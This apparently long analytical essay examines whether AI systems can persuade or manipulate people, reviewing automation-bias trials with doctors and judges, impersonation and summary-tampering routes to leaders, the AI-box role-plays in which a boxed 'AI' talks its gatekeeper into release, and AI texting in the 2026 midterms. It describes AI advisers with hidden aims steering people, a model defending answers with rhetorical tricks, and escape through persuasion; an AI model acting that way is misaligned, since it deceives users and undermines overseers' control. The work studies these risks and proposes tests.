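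Barnes takes seriously the evolutionary argument that there shouldn't be many easy tricks left to find, because our ancestors gained by manipulating others and by resisting manipulation. Barnes notes that MKUltra, the CIA's mind-control research programme, had little success, although it doesn't seem to have been a careful one. Only about 5 per cent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. If a short message could transform people's politics, more of them would presumably have switched.

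The evolutionary argument makes it seem very unlikely that a sentence or a video could take over a person's mind. But Barnes applies it to short interactions with people the target has no reason to trust, whereas people interact with a daily assistant at length and have reason to trust it. Friends and partners probably influence people much more than strangers do, and their influence is limited mostly by the number of hours in the day, a limit an AI system doesn't have.

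Vigilance also relies on cues that may not work for machines. A human liar risks his reputation with people who know him, may contradict himself, and has to spend time to flatter someone for months. A chatbot can be patient with everybody without extra effort, so people can't judge its intentions by its patience.

The experiments provide little evidence that people are vigilant, at least about ordinary political claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were associated with about as much opinion change as true ones. Mercier and Sperber could fairly reply that participants had little at stake and no easy way to check the claims. Someone deciding whether to have an operation would probably be more careful, but no study has tested whether she would notice a manipulation method that nobody had described to her.

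### Would the manipulator learn enough?

A system can learn to manipulate people only if it gets feedback on what works. Barnes points out that a rough form of this feedback is cheap. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations, each followed by a question about what the person now thinks.

What people say just after a conversation is poor feedback for a system learning to persuade, because it is not always what they believe. People profess some beliefs mostly to show which group they belong to, and those may be easy to shift without changing how anyone acts. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that most of AI's effect on opinions had gone months later, so a system trained on immediate answers might mostly learn to produce changes that don't last.

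Barnes replies that developers can run follow-up surveys or watch how people's use of a product changes over time. A score based on someone's opinion several days later would still be much easier to learn from than the results of a plan that took years. People also talk to assistants every day, and each new conversation provides some evidence of the previous one's effect.

Manipulation of a single leader is very hard to detect because there is no sample to study, but it is also hard to perfect because the manipulator gets much less feedback. It can't practise on a prime minister a thousand times, so it would have to practise on other people, or on a simulation of her, and hope that what it learned carried over. The adversaries that learned to steer players in simple games became much less effective against a kind of player they had not trained on.

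A manipulator learns which methods work by trying them in conversations, which someone could report or study. If the manipulator needs hundreds of attempts to tell a good method from a useless one, investigators may be able to learn something from those attempts too. But they would need to see the records, and a company that tests its chatbot on its own customers has no need to publish them.

### Consequences and rivals

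A customer who follows bad advice and buys B will wake up groggy, and if enough customers do, some of them will compare their experiences. Unlike computers, societies respond to strange events by looking for causes, changing their habits and passing laws, and they can do this without understanding how someone manipulated them.

Learning from harm works well when the harm comes quickly and has an obvious source, as when someone feels groggy the morning after taking a new supplement. A voter who supports a trade policy because of slanted advice may never learn that it was a mistake, and if the economy suffers, there will be many other possible explanations. Barnes's assistant would be hard to catch this way because it is right wherever the user can see the results.

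Competition between persuaders offers another kind of protection because it gives rivals a motive to expose manipulation. The company that makes supplement A has a strong reason to tell the public about the grogginess, and an opposition party has a strong reason to expose a government's tricks. If all sides have equally capable systems, each should be able to work out what the others are doing, although how well AI systems can detect manipulation is a separate question. True claims might even have an advantage because they are easier to defend.

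People only benefit if they hear from the rivals, and someone who gets her news through one assistant may not. Barnes describes a worse possibility, in which fear of manipulation leads people to shut out every source that disagrees with them and to shield their children from those sources. They would feel safer, but they would no longer hear from anyone likely to tell them that their own side was manipulating them.

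A manipulator's rivals have reasons to stay silent or to lie. A company that discovers a competitor's new method might copy it instead of exposing it. A politician can accuse an honest opponent of manipulation, and if this happens often enough, the public will have trouble telling which accusations are true. Competition helps expose manipulation most when someone with no stake in the result can check the claims, as courts and scientific journals try to do.

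### Would a slight advantage be enough?

Most of these objections are weaker against a method of persuasion that is only slightly better than what people can already do than against one that is both overwhelming and invisible. Suppose each person who holds a political idea passes it on 10 per cent more often than people who hold a rival idea. If both ideas start with the same number of followers and nothing else differs, after ten rounds the first will be gaining about 2.6 times as many new followers as the second. A shift of one percentage point can also decide a close election.

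Small effects are also much harder to detect. A study might compare people who used a chatbot with similar people who did not. If 60 per cent of users and 40 per cent of non-users made a particular choice, the study would need about 50 people in each group for an even chance of showing that the difference wasn't luck. If the figures were 51 and 50 per cent, it would need about 20,000 in each.

The calculation about competing ideas assumes that a slight advantage lasts through ten rounds, but the advantage would disappear if the other side obtained the same tools or people lost interest. Campaigns with more money or better candidates have always had larger advantages. Barnes thought the danger from persuasion by itself was perhaps a tenth as large as the danger from AI systems that pursue goals their makers never intended, but still serious enough to be worth some effort. The argument for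 worrying about slight advantages claims less than the argument about irresistible persuasion and is much more believable, since it requires only a chatbot somewhat better than those researchers have already tested and a public that doesn't track the effect.

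## Are leaders and experts harder to manipulate?

In the few experiments that compare experts with novices, experts resisted wrong advice from an AI better but still followed it often. Hardly any of this research involves an adviser with a hidden aim. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a minister or head of government could resist such an adviser.

In the contest between AI and champion debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited experts to persuade members of the public, who took part online for about £12 an hour. The study therefore did not test whether leaders or experts are harder to persuade. A minister could conclude from it that a chatbot may argue better than the lobbyists she meets, but not that she would be harder to persuade than the participants.

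### Does knowing the subject help?

The study's closest evidence on this question is that AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the policy (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less). Of the 14 participant characteristics the researchers checked, only knowledge of the policy and initial opinion reliably affected the size of the lead.

Both figures measure the difference between AI and human persuasion, so they don't show how far AI moved anyone. A gap of 5.4 points among the better-informed people could mean that AI moved them 12.4 points and humans 7.0, or that AI moved them 8.0 and humans 2.6. In the second case, their knowledge would have protected them much better.

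The better-informed participants were also not specialists, and nobody knows whether the pattern continues among people who have, for example, drafted a pensions bill. Changing one's mind about the monarchy is not a mistake, because the question has no right answer. To measure resistance to manipulation, researchers need questions with right answers and an adviser that steers people towards wrong ones.

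### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical researchers have come closest to testing this. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial with doctors in Pakistan. The 44 who took part had all completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

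Doctors whose AI suggestions contained errors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for doctors whose suggestions contained none, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points. Only three of the six cases had altered suggestions, so if the errors did not affect scores on the other three, they lowered scores on the altered cases by about 28 points on average. Looking at the suggestions was optional, and about 70 per cent of the doctors in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

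However, the trial had no group that worked without AI. The control group received correct suggestions, so the gap comes partly from help that the other doctors missed and partly from harm caused by the errors. The scores can't show how many doctors abandoned a diagnosis they would otherwise have got right.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by recording each doctor's answer before showing the AI's. In the study, 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. The AI showed its answer with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and the doctors judged whether these sources supported the answer before making a final choice.

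On 48 occasions a doctor had the right answer and then saw the system give a wrong one. In 25 of these cases, the doctor thought none of the sources supported the system's answer, and kept the right answer 23 times. In the other 23 cases, at least one source seemed to support the wrong answer, and the doctor kept the right one only 8 times.

These errors were accidental and the numbers are small. The questions on which a wrong answer looked well supported may also have been the hardest. But careful experts are supposed to check sources, and here doctors usually gave up a correct answer when the sources seemed to support a wrong one. A manipulator who knew that an expert would read the sources could choose ones that seemed to support the manipulator's claim.

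Experience seems to help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

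| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists lost about 37 points and the inexperienced ones about 60. These losses are again measured against performance with correct suggestions, not against working alone. The product's early advice had been good, so the radiologists had reason to trust it, much like the user of the assistant that Barnes imagined.

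A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave some doctors help in deciding when to distrust an AI's suggestions. All 72 doctors had AI training and worked through six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, which were deliberately wrong in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Most people know far less about which advice to distrust. A minister reading a slanted briefing would have no such signal unless some other system could recognise the slant.

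### When experts question the adviser

Experts can also test an adviser by questioning it. MIT Sloan describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, many of which asked the model to clarify or justify its suggestions, and classified the persuasive tactics in its replies. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244 and reports that the model tended to respond to challenges by arguing harder, with appeals to credibility, logic and emotion, instead of reconsidering.

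This may not count as manipulation, because nobody had given the model a hidden aim, but it still makes questioning less useful as a test. Questioning exposes a bad answer only if bad answers are harder to defend than good ones, and a fluent model may defend both equally well.

Judging an adviser by its overall record has a different weakness, because an adviser can deserve its good reputation and still mislead someone about the decision that matters most. Schoenegger and Park (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave people six forecasting questions and access to an AI assistant. One version gave high-quality advice, while the researchers designed the other to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. People with either assistant made forecasts that were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than those of a control group with a weaker model. The 991 participants were not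 necessarily experienced forecasters, but flawed advice also improved the overall accuracy of Chanda and colleagues' dermatologists, from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The system led them to correct 110 wrong answers and to change 23 right answers to wrong ones.

### Cadets and judges

Some evidence suggests that training helps people in government too. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 US Army cadets at West Point to identify a military target. The cadets then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. They were less likely to rely too heavily on the algorithm than 702 demographically similar members of the public from nine countries.

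Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education in AI and high-stakes decisions may explain this but say they can't prove it. Timing may also matter. The cadets took the test in May 2025, while the public had taken it for a study published in 2024, when fewer people were used to AI. The cadets were also students in an introductory course, decades away from commanding an army.

Judges often overrule algorithms. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites an experiment in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. This independence helps only if the recommendations they reject are wrong. In another study in the review, some of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm, apparently because they picked out relevant facts that it did not have. Others did worse, and were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address,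 which was a poor predictor of misconduct before trial.

The largest experiment with officials, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), measured productivity. It randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, about half of the country's total, to three groups. The first received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in its use, the second received the assistant and only general training in technology and law, and the third received only the general training. Courts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases, and the rate of appeals fell slightly.

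The researchers compared the judges' written opinions to look for shifts in language about gender and religion, and found little change, though nobody had tried to manipulate these judges. A comparison like this might reveal an assistant slanting judgments across a country, but not one slanting a single prime minister's decisions.

### Letters to legislators

An early experiment tested whether serving politicians could recognise the source of a message. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner asked students to write letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes, and used these to get OpenAI's GPT-3 to write more. They then sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 US state legislators, as they explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*.

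Legislators replied to 17.3 per cent of the human letters and 15.4 per cent of the AI ones, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. There was almost no difference in reply rates on gun control and health, but the rate for AI letters was about four percentage points lower on policing, taxes and reproductive rights.

Kreps and Kriner treated a reply as a sign that the legislator found the letter credible. That is reasonable on average, because a busy office is unlikely to answer gibberish, but staff might reply without considering who wrote the letter. A reply also doesn't show that a legislator's vote changed. Some of the AI letters contained mistakes that suggested a machine wrote them, such as one from a "Rebecca Johnson" who called herself a single father. Current models would rarely make that mistake. Later experiments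 with professionals have mostly studied how they use AI advice, and none appears to have repeated this test on legislators with a current model or measured how such letters affect their votes.

### Four routes to a leader

A manipulator who can't get a meeting with a leader can write to her, imitate someone she trusts, reach her through her staff's software, or influence the chatbot she uses, and each route avoids a different check.

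Writing to officials in bulk used to leave obvious traces. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on internet regulation in 2017, it received 21.7 million. One student had submitted about seven million with an automated script, and an opposing campaign had sent more than eight million. Kreps and Kriner point out that the fakes were easy to detect because only 6 per cent of the comments were unique. A language model can word each comment differently. Politicians have also long taken the effort of writing a letter as a sign that the writer cared about the subject, and language models weaken that signal. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators should rely more on polls and public meetings.

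An impostor who imitates a colleague avoids the suspicion that a stranger would face. In May 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that someone was posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in messages and calls to senators, governors and business executives. Some recipients heard a voice that sounded like hers. In July the *Washington Post* reported on a State Department cable about an impostor who had used AI to imitate the voice and writing of Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. The impostor had contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress.

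Some people who heard from the Wiles impersonator became suspicious not because of the voice but because the caller asked questions about Donald Trump that Wiles could have answered herself. These cases became public because someone caught them, so we can't infer much from them about how often such attempts succeed. An official can defeat this method, even if she can't recognize a fake voice, by hanging up and calling the colleague on a number she already has.

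A less obvious way to manipulate leaders is through the AI tools their staff use to summarise documents. A contributor to The Foreign Service Journal (2026) warned that someone could corrupt a translation or summarising tool to cause miscommunication. A leader who reads only the summary can't notice what it leaves out, and her staff can't either unless they read the original. Tools that generate options carry a similar risk. The US Defense Department has been moving towards generative AI that helps senior officials plan for scenarios and develop courses of action, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act*. An official might carefully weigh three proposals without knowing that the software had dropped a fourth.

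When a leader consults a chatbot herself, she may bypass her staff. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, drew criticism after telling a newspaper that he quite often used AI tools for a second opinion. Earlier that year *New Scientist* used freedom of information law to obtain ChatGPT records from Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Those questions were harmless. The disclosure shows that outsiders can sometimes inspect such conversations, but only afterwards and if the law covers them.

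The World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* discusses a warning that people in authority might come to depend on a chatbot so heavily that they could not make decisions without it. This dependence could develop without any manipulator, but it would give enormous influence to anyone who could alter the chatbot's advice.

### Are leaders better protected than voters?

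Leaders spend their careers among people who want something from them, and most have learned to ask what a visitor stands to gain. They also have rivals who would be delighted to expose a mistake. And they rarely decide important things alone. Suppose a slanted claim has to get past three advisers, each of whom has a 50 per cent chance of missing it. If they judge independently, it gets past all three one time in eight:

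$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.125$$

If three advisers have all read the same AI summary and have no other source, they may all miss the same manipulation, and the chance of this could be as high as one in two. Three advisers then provide no more protection than one. Procedures work best when the people who follow them get their information from different sources, which is less likely if a government buys the same AI system for every department.

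Leaders are also short of time, so summaries appeal to them and they have little time for checking. They leave a long public record of speeches, interviews and votes that someone could use to build a simulation of them. Short personal profiles added little to persuasion in experiments, but a leader's public record may contain far more material. A campaign can also concentrate its money on a leader, spending a million dollars on one minister instead of one dollar on each of a million voters.

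*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a survey of national-security professionals in which respondents complained that senior officials lack technical expertise. Ninety-six per cent agreed that humans, not AI, should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. That rule would keep AI from giving the order, but the person deciding could still be misled about what is happening.

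A leader's staff probably protect her from manipulation better than her own judgement does. The experiments with doctors give little reason to think that intelligence and training are enough, while a second source of information helps even if nobody suspects manipulation. The most exposed leader would be one who trusts her own judgement, distrusts her staff and consults a chatbot alone.

### The AI-box role-plays

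People who worry about AI manipulating experts often mention role-plays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety. In 2002 he heard people argue that a dangerous AI would be safe if its keepers confined it to a computer and let it communicate only by text. He offered to play the AI in a typed conversation of at least two hours. The other player, the gatekeeper, had to keep talking but could refuse every request to let the AI out. Yudkowsky could not offer real-world rewards.

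The first two gatekeepers both let Yudkowsky out, although they had been confident that they wouldn't. He later wrote that he had played three more games for thousands of dollars, winning the first and losing the other two.

The games suggest that people's confidence that they can resist persuasion is a poor guide to how they will behave. Otherwise they are weak evidence. There were only five, the players were volunteers rather than a random sample, and the persuader was human. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can tell what worked. He may have found an argument that would persuade a real guard, or one that made sense only in a game, such as that losing would make a useful point about AI safety. Gatekeepers who gave in released no actual AI and lost at most some money. With lives at stake, a guard might stop replying, which the rules did not allow.

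### A test on experts

Researchers could use existing methods to test whether experts are harder to manipulate. They might ask budget officials and laypeople to judge past public projects with the names removed. Only the researchers would know which projects had run far over budget. Forecasting questions would also work, and nobody could look up the answers, but the researchers could not score them until the events had happened.

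The study would randomly assign participants to work alone, with an honest AI adviser, or with an adviser that had a hidden aim of steering them to a particular wrong answer. The people working alone would provide the baseline that the first trial with Pakistani doctors lacked. Others would get the dishonest adviser after a warning. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) offers a model for the warnings. In its second study, some participants received no warning before talking to a persuasive AI, some received a general one, and some also learned the AI's specific motives.

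The researchers would choose the wrong answer for each case in advance, and outside experts would score the participants' written reasoning without knowing which adviser anyone had used. The main result would be:

$$\text{steering effect} = P(\text{planted error} \mid \text{hidden aim}) - P(\text{same error} \mid \text{honest adviser})$$

Suppose experts chose the planted error 35 per cent of the time with the dishonest adviser and 20 per cent with the honest one, a steering effect of 15 percentage points. If laypeople chose it 50 and 20 per cent of the time, their steering effect would be 30 points, and the experts would be harder to manipulate. If each person answered one question, researchers would need about 280 people in each of the four groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. They would need about 560 experts in total, many more than the 44 and 72 doctors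 in the trials with deliberate errors. Giving each person several cases would reduce the number needed, although someone who became suspicious in one case would probably stay suspicious in the next.

After answering, participants would say whether they thought the adviser had been steering them, and towards what. The false-alarm rate would be how often they suspected the honest adviser. The dishonest adviser should also be free to develop its own methods, ideally by practising on other experts first. If it used only known tactics, the test could not show how experts would cope with a new one.

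Consent is awkward because people can't agree to a particular deception without learning about it. They could instead agree to a series of exercises, knowing that some might contain misleading advice but not which ones. Even this would put them on guard, so they would probably resist manipulation better than on an ordinary working day. Afterwards, the researchers would explain the study, show participants how the adviser had tried to steer them, and let them withdraw their data. The researchers would also have to keep the transcripts secure, since a record of what sways officials would be useful to anyone who wanted to manipulate them.

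Researchers could not recruit hundreds of heads of government for a manipulation test, but ministers' offices already take part in crisis exercises. With the participants' prior agreement, the organisers could include a slanted AI summary in some offices' briefing papers and an accurate one in the others'. They could then check whether staff caught the slanted summary before it reached the minister.

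## How much AI persuasion has been found outside the laboratory?

Very little AI persuasion has been found outside the laboratory, considering how strong the effects are in experiments. Political campaigns, covert operators in several countries and people running fake accounts have all used AI to try to change minds, but there is little public evidence that they changed many. The clearest exception is the secret experiment on Reddit, where users who didn't know they were arguing with an AI said it had changed their view.

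In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it reached superhuman general intelligence. Chatbots now change volunteers' opinions more than champion debaters do, and any campaign can pay to use one, so one might expect to see their effects in elections.

### Why experiments and experience disagree

Tadepalli (2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*) accepts the experimental results but argues that they don't carry over outside the laboratory. He calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have already agreed to give the chatbot their attention, they treat it as a trusted source by default, and their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly. A canvasser at someone's door has none of these advantages. The small effects on Americans' choice between Harris and Trump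 fit this account, since most people had firm views about Trump.

Tadepalli considers only direct attempts to communicate information and opinions, so his argument doesn't cover a company that quietly changes which posts its platform recommends.

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. At those rates, a million dollars would persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. That would help a campaign, but the saving is modest given that a language model's messages cost almost nothing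 to produce. Presumably most of the money goes on finding people who will listen.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) rates AI systems' persuasive ability somewhere between that of the median human and that of the median professional, such as an ordinary salesperson or diplomat. The experiments suggest a higher rating, but Linch gives more weight to an overall impression that AI persuasion has had little reach or impact in the world. Linch is moderately uncertain about the estimate and thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or hacking.

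Linch and Simon disagree partly about what counts as persuasion. Linch includes capturing attention, building relationships and even inventing ideologies, so by that definition a chatbot whose messages go unanswered is a mediocre persuader, while for Simon it could be a good persuader that lacks an audience. This matters because if attention is the main obstacle, a company whose chatbot people already consult could have a lot of influence without improving the model.

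It also affects a larger conclusion Tadepalli wants to draw. He sees persuasion as a rare chance to check whether AI's progress on tasks with clear right answers extends to fuzzier ones, such as research. But if people ignore campaign texts, whoever writes them, the texts' failure is weak evidence of how well AI handles fuzzy tasks.

Linch also gives some evidence that experiments can understate what AI can do. When OpenAI asked contractors to rate arguments, GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile of human arguments from r/ChangeMyView. In the secret experiment on that forum, the AI accounts reached the 98th percentile of users. The two percentiles measure different things, because the contractors judged the quality of arguments while the forum's users said whether their own views had changed. The researchers' accounts also lied about who they were, which Linch considers more realistic,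 since real manipulators would lie too. But although the forum was a real setting, attention was unusually easy to get there because people visit it to hear arguments against their opinions.

### AI in the 2026 midterm campaigns

The American midterm elections of November 2026 gave campaigns a chance to use conversational AI on voters who had not volunteered for a study. Several firms sold campaigns software that could hold thousands of text conversations at once. KIOS's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* reports that one of these firms, Convos, had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and by July 2026 had signed up about half of its target of 100.

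A campaign would give Convos its speeches, press releases and website, and the firm says its agent discusses only that material. A human usually wrote and sent the first text, and the AI took over if the voter replied. Convos advised campaigns to keep that first text to a sentence, an introduction and a question.

Vector Political, a Democratic firm, trained its agents in deep canvassing, which means listening at length before arguing. This may not have been the most persuasive method, given its results in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, but it did get some people to talk. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports Vector's account of a woman who told an agent about coming to terms with her parents' racism, then said she had never told anyone before.

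Vector says the agent had told this woman at the start that it was a "digital assistant". Most states did not require this disclosure, but California and North Dakota required campaigns to make it in the first message, and New Jersey was considering a disclosure rule in July. Convos showed CBS News a demonstration bot built around Trump's 2024 campaign, though not connected with it. The bot introduced itself as "an Agent from the Trump 2024 team", which many voters would take to mean a person. In another demonstration, when the reporters asked whether they were talking to a campaign worker, the bot replied that it was a digital assistant.

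Voters could easily guess that these texts were meant to win votes. They were less likely to know that Convos's software scored each person from 0 (despised the candidate) to 100 (committed supporter), or that campaigns could receive full transcripts. The score helped campaigns decide whom to contact again, but it didn't measure persuasion, because a voter who scored 80 might have felt the same way before the conversation.

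Most voters who were texted never replied. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people, or 1.7 per cent, had a conversation with his AI agent. Vector reported more than 3 million texts and 35,000 conversations across its campaigns, and said that 10 to 20 per cent of people who replied stayed for at least an hour. Tadepalli presents the 10 to 20 per cent and Parsi's 1.7 per cent as results from a single campaign, but the first figure is Vector's claim about its own work. An hour-long text conversation may also take only a few minutes of a person's attention.

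### What people learned after the vote

Public evaluations of these conversations are hard to find. The firms told KIOS that their clients were reluctant to discuss the technology openly, partly to protect their methods and partly because they didn't know how the public would react. Advertisements received more attention. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) cites an estimate from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, that campaigns and their allies spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. More than 90 per cent of that money supported Republicans, many of whom lost.

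Strategists told NHPR that the advertisements had not been pivotal. Some were absurd, such as one that showed Democrats hiding in a Trojan horse to take over Michigan. A voter in Texas remembered thinking that the advertisements he saw were clearly fake, but couldn't remember what they said. Their poor quality had made them easy to spot. One Republican strategist expects that voters won't be able to tell real from fake by 2028.

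A candidate who lost might have lost by more without the advertisements, so the results alone don't show that the advertisements failed. Tadepalli tries to address this by comparing the results with the polls. He argues that if AI advertising had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. In key races, the polls instead underestimated Democrats by about four points.

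This is reasonable evidence against a large late swing caused by AI advertising, but it is almost no evidence about the effect of the text conversations. It would be silly to credit the polling error to the AI texting that Vector and Parsi did for Democrats, because polls go wrong for many reasons and Republicans were using AI too. Polling errors also can't reveal persuasion that happened before the pollsters called, because the polls would already reflect it.

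Researchers at Princeton examined how ChatGPT answers voters who ask it for information. According to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026), they recruited people in five states with close Senate races and sent the same questions through each person's account, with ChatGPT's memory of the user switched on and off. Before the vote, ChatGPT named a candidate who matched the user's priorities in 2 of 576 answers to questions asking for voting advice. About a week after the vote, when asked whom the user should have voted for, it did so in 34 of 616 answers.

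With memory on, the later answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.08 standard deviations, but this lean could be due to chance. The audit found little sign that ChatGPT was pushing people towards a candidate while they could still vote, but it didn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

### How much could 35,000 conversations do?

Suppose the experiments are right, and a conversation with an AI moves a person's opinion by 12.9 points, the immediate average in Hackenburg and colleagues' contests. The average shift for each text that Vector sent would then be:

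$$\frac{35{,}000}{3{,}000{,}000} \times 12.9 \approx 0.15 \text{ points}$$

About 1.2 per cent of the texts led to a conversation, so even a large effect on the people who talked becomes very small when averaged over everyone who was texted. The calculation assumes that each text went to a different person, that each conversation was with a different person, and that texts without a conversation had no effect. It also assumes that voters who replied were as easy to persuade as paid participants, and that a text exchange about a candidate is as persuasive as a 14-minute conversation about a policy.

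The assumption that each text went to a different person is probably wrong, because campaigns often text the same voter several times. In July, Vector told KIOS that 5 to 10 per cent of people responded to its texts, although only about 1 per cent of texts led to a conversation. Repeated texts could explain some of the difference, as could people who replied only to refuse. The table shows what happens if each person received five texts, and if the effect was smaller than 12.9 points.

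| Effect on a person who has a conversation | Average shift, one text per person | Average shift, five texts per person |
|---|---|---|
| 12.9 points (British policies, measured at once) | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 3.9 points (likely Trump voters talking to the pro-Harris model) | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 1.9 points (British policies, months later) | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The middle row is probably the best guide to a partisan race, though its figure comes from people who had agreed to take part. The effect would also fade before polling day, since only about a third of it lasted a month.

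Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports David Rand's figure that about one in 25 American participants changed which candidate they intended to vote for, though he cautioned that intentions are not votes. At that rate, Vector's 35,000 conversations would have changed the voting intentions of 1,400 people, spread over every campaign it worked for, and Parsi's 400 would have changed those of 16. Both numbers are probably too high, because some of the people who replied must have been supporters already. An effect of that size could decide a very close local race but would go unnoticed in almost any other.

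The calculation leaves out one indirect use of the texts. Parsi personally phoned the voters whom the system rated as strongly opposed to him. If he persuaded some of them, the AI helped by identifying whom to call.

A campaign would have great difficulty measuring a shift of 0.15 points. If it texted a random half of its voters and surveyed everyone afterwards, it would need more than 600,000 responses from each half for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, assuming answers on the 0 to 100 scale had a standard deviation of 30. The lack of a visible effect in the midterms is therefore to be expected, even if conversations with voters had exactly the effects measured in the experiments.

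Reaching people would be a much smaller problem for an assistant they choose to consult. If 40 per cent of voters used one assistant and it moved each of them by one point, the average shift across the whole electorate would be 0.4 points. That is more than twice the shift from each of Vector's texts in the first row, although the effect on each user would be a thirteenth as large.

### Covert influence operations

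Covert operations try to change opinion while hiding who is behind the messages. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations in Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. According to Tadepalli, none of the five operations in its first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads. None had attracted much attention from real audiences. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because other people weren't replying.

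The scale doesn't measure persuasion, but a low score is good evidence that an operation had little influence, since people can't be convinced by posts they never see. A high score would be harder to interpret, because a post may spread widely even if most readers dismiss it. To learn whether an operation changed anyone's beliefs, researchers would have to compare people who saw its posts with similar people who didn't.

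OpenAI was well placed to find these operations because they used its model. An operator running a freely available model on private computers would leave no usage records with OpenAI or any other company. The operations a company catches may also be clumsier than those it misses. The first report is from 2024, so it can't show what operators have achieved with newer models.

Tadepalli describes an investigation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that found hundreds of sockpuppets (accounts run under invented identities) arguing against export controls and for letting Nvidia sell its chips to China. He doubts that a slick line from an unknown account has ever changed anyone's mind.

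He may well be right, but we can't settle the question by asking people what they remember. Someone who gradually came to think that export controls were unpopular would probably not remember which accounts had given her that impression. The accounts might also persuade people without a convincing argument, if enough of them made a minority view look common.

### Small effects, little use or poor detection?

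Little AI persuasion has been found outside the laboratory, possibly because it works badly there, because people have not yet used it much on real audiences, or because it works without anyone noticing. All three explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | A controlled test on people who reply to real messages would find | As AI conversations became more common | Company records would show |
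|---|---|---|---|
| Small effects | A much smaller effect than in experiments | Total influence would stay small | Many conversations that changed little |
| Little use | An effect about as large as in experiments | Total influence would grow | Few persuasive conversations so far |
| Poor detection | Possibly a large effect | Influence might grow without public signs of it | Shifts that polls and journalists had missed |

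The test in the second column would be fairly cheap to run. When a voter replied to a campaign text, software could randomly assign her to a persuasive agent or to one that only answered practical questions, such as where to vote. A survey a few days later would compare the two groups. If answers varied as much as before, detecting an effect of 12.9 points would take about 85 people in each group, and detecting one of 2 points would take about 3,500 in each. Vector had enough conversations to detect the 2-point effect if one person in five answered the survey.

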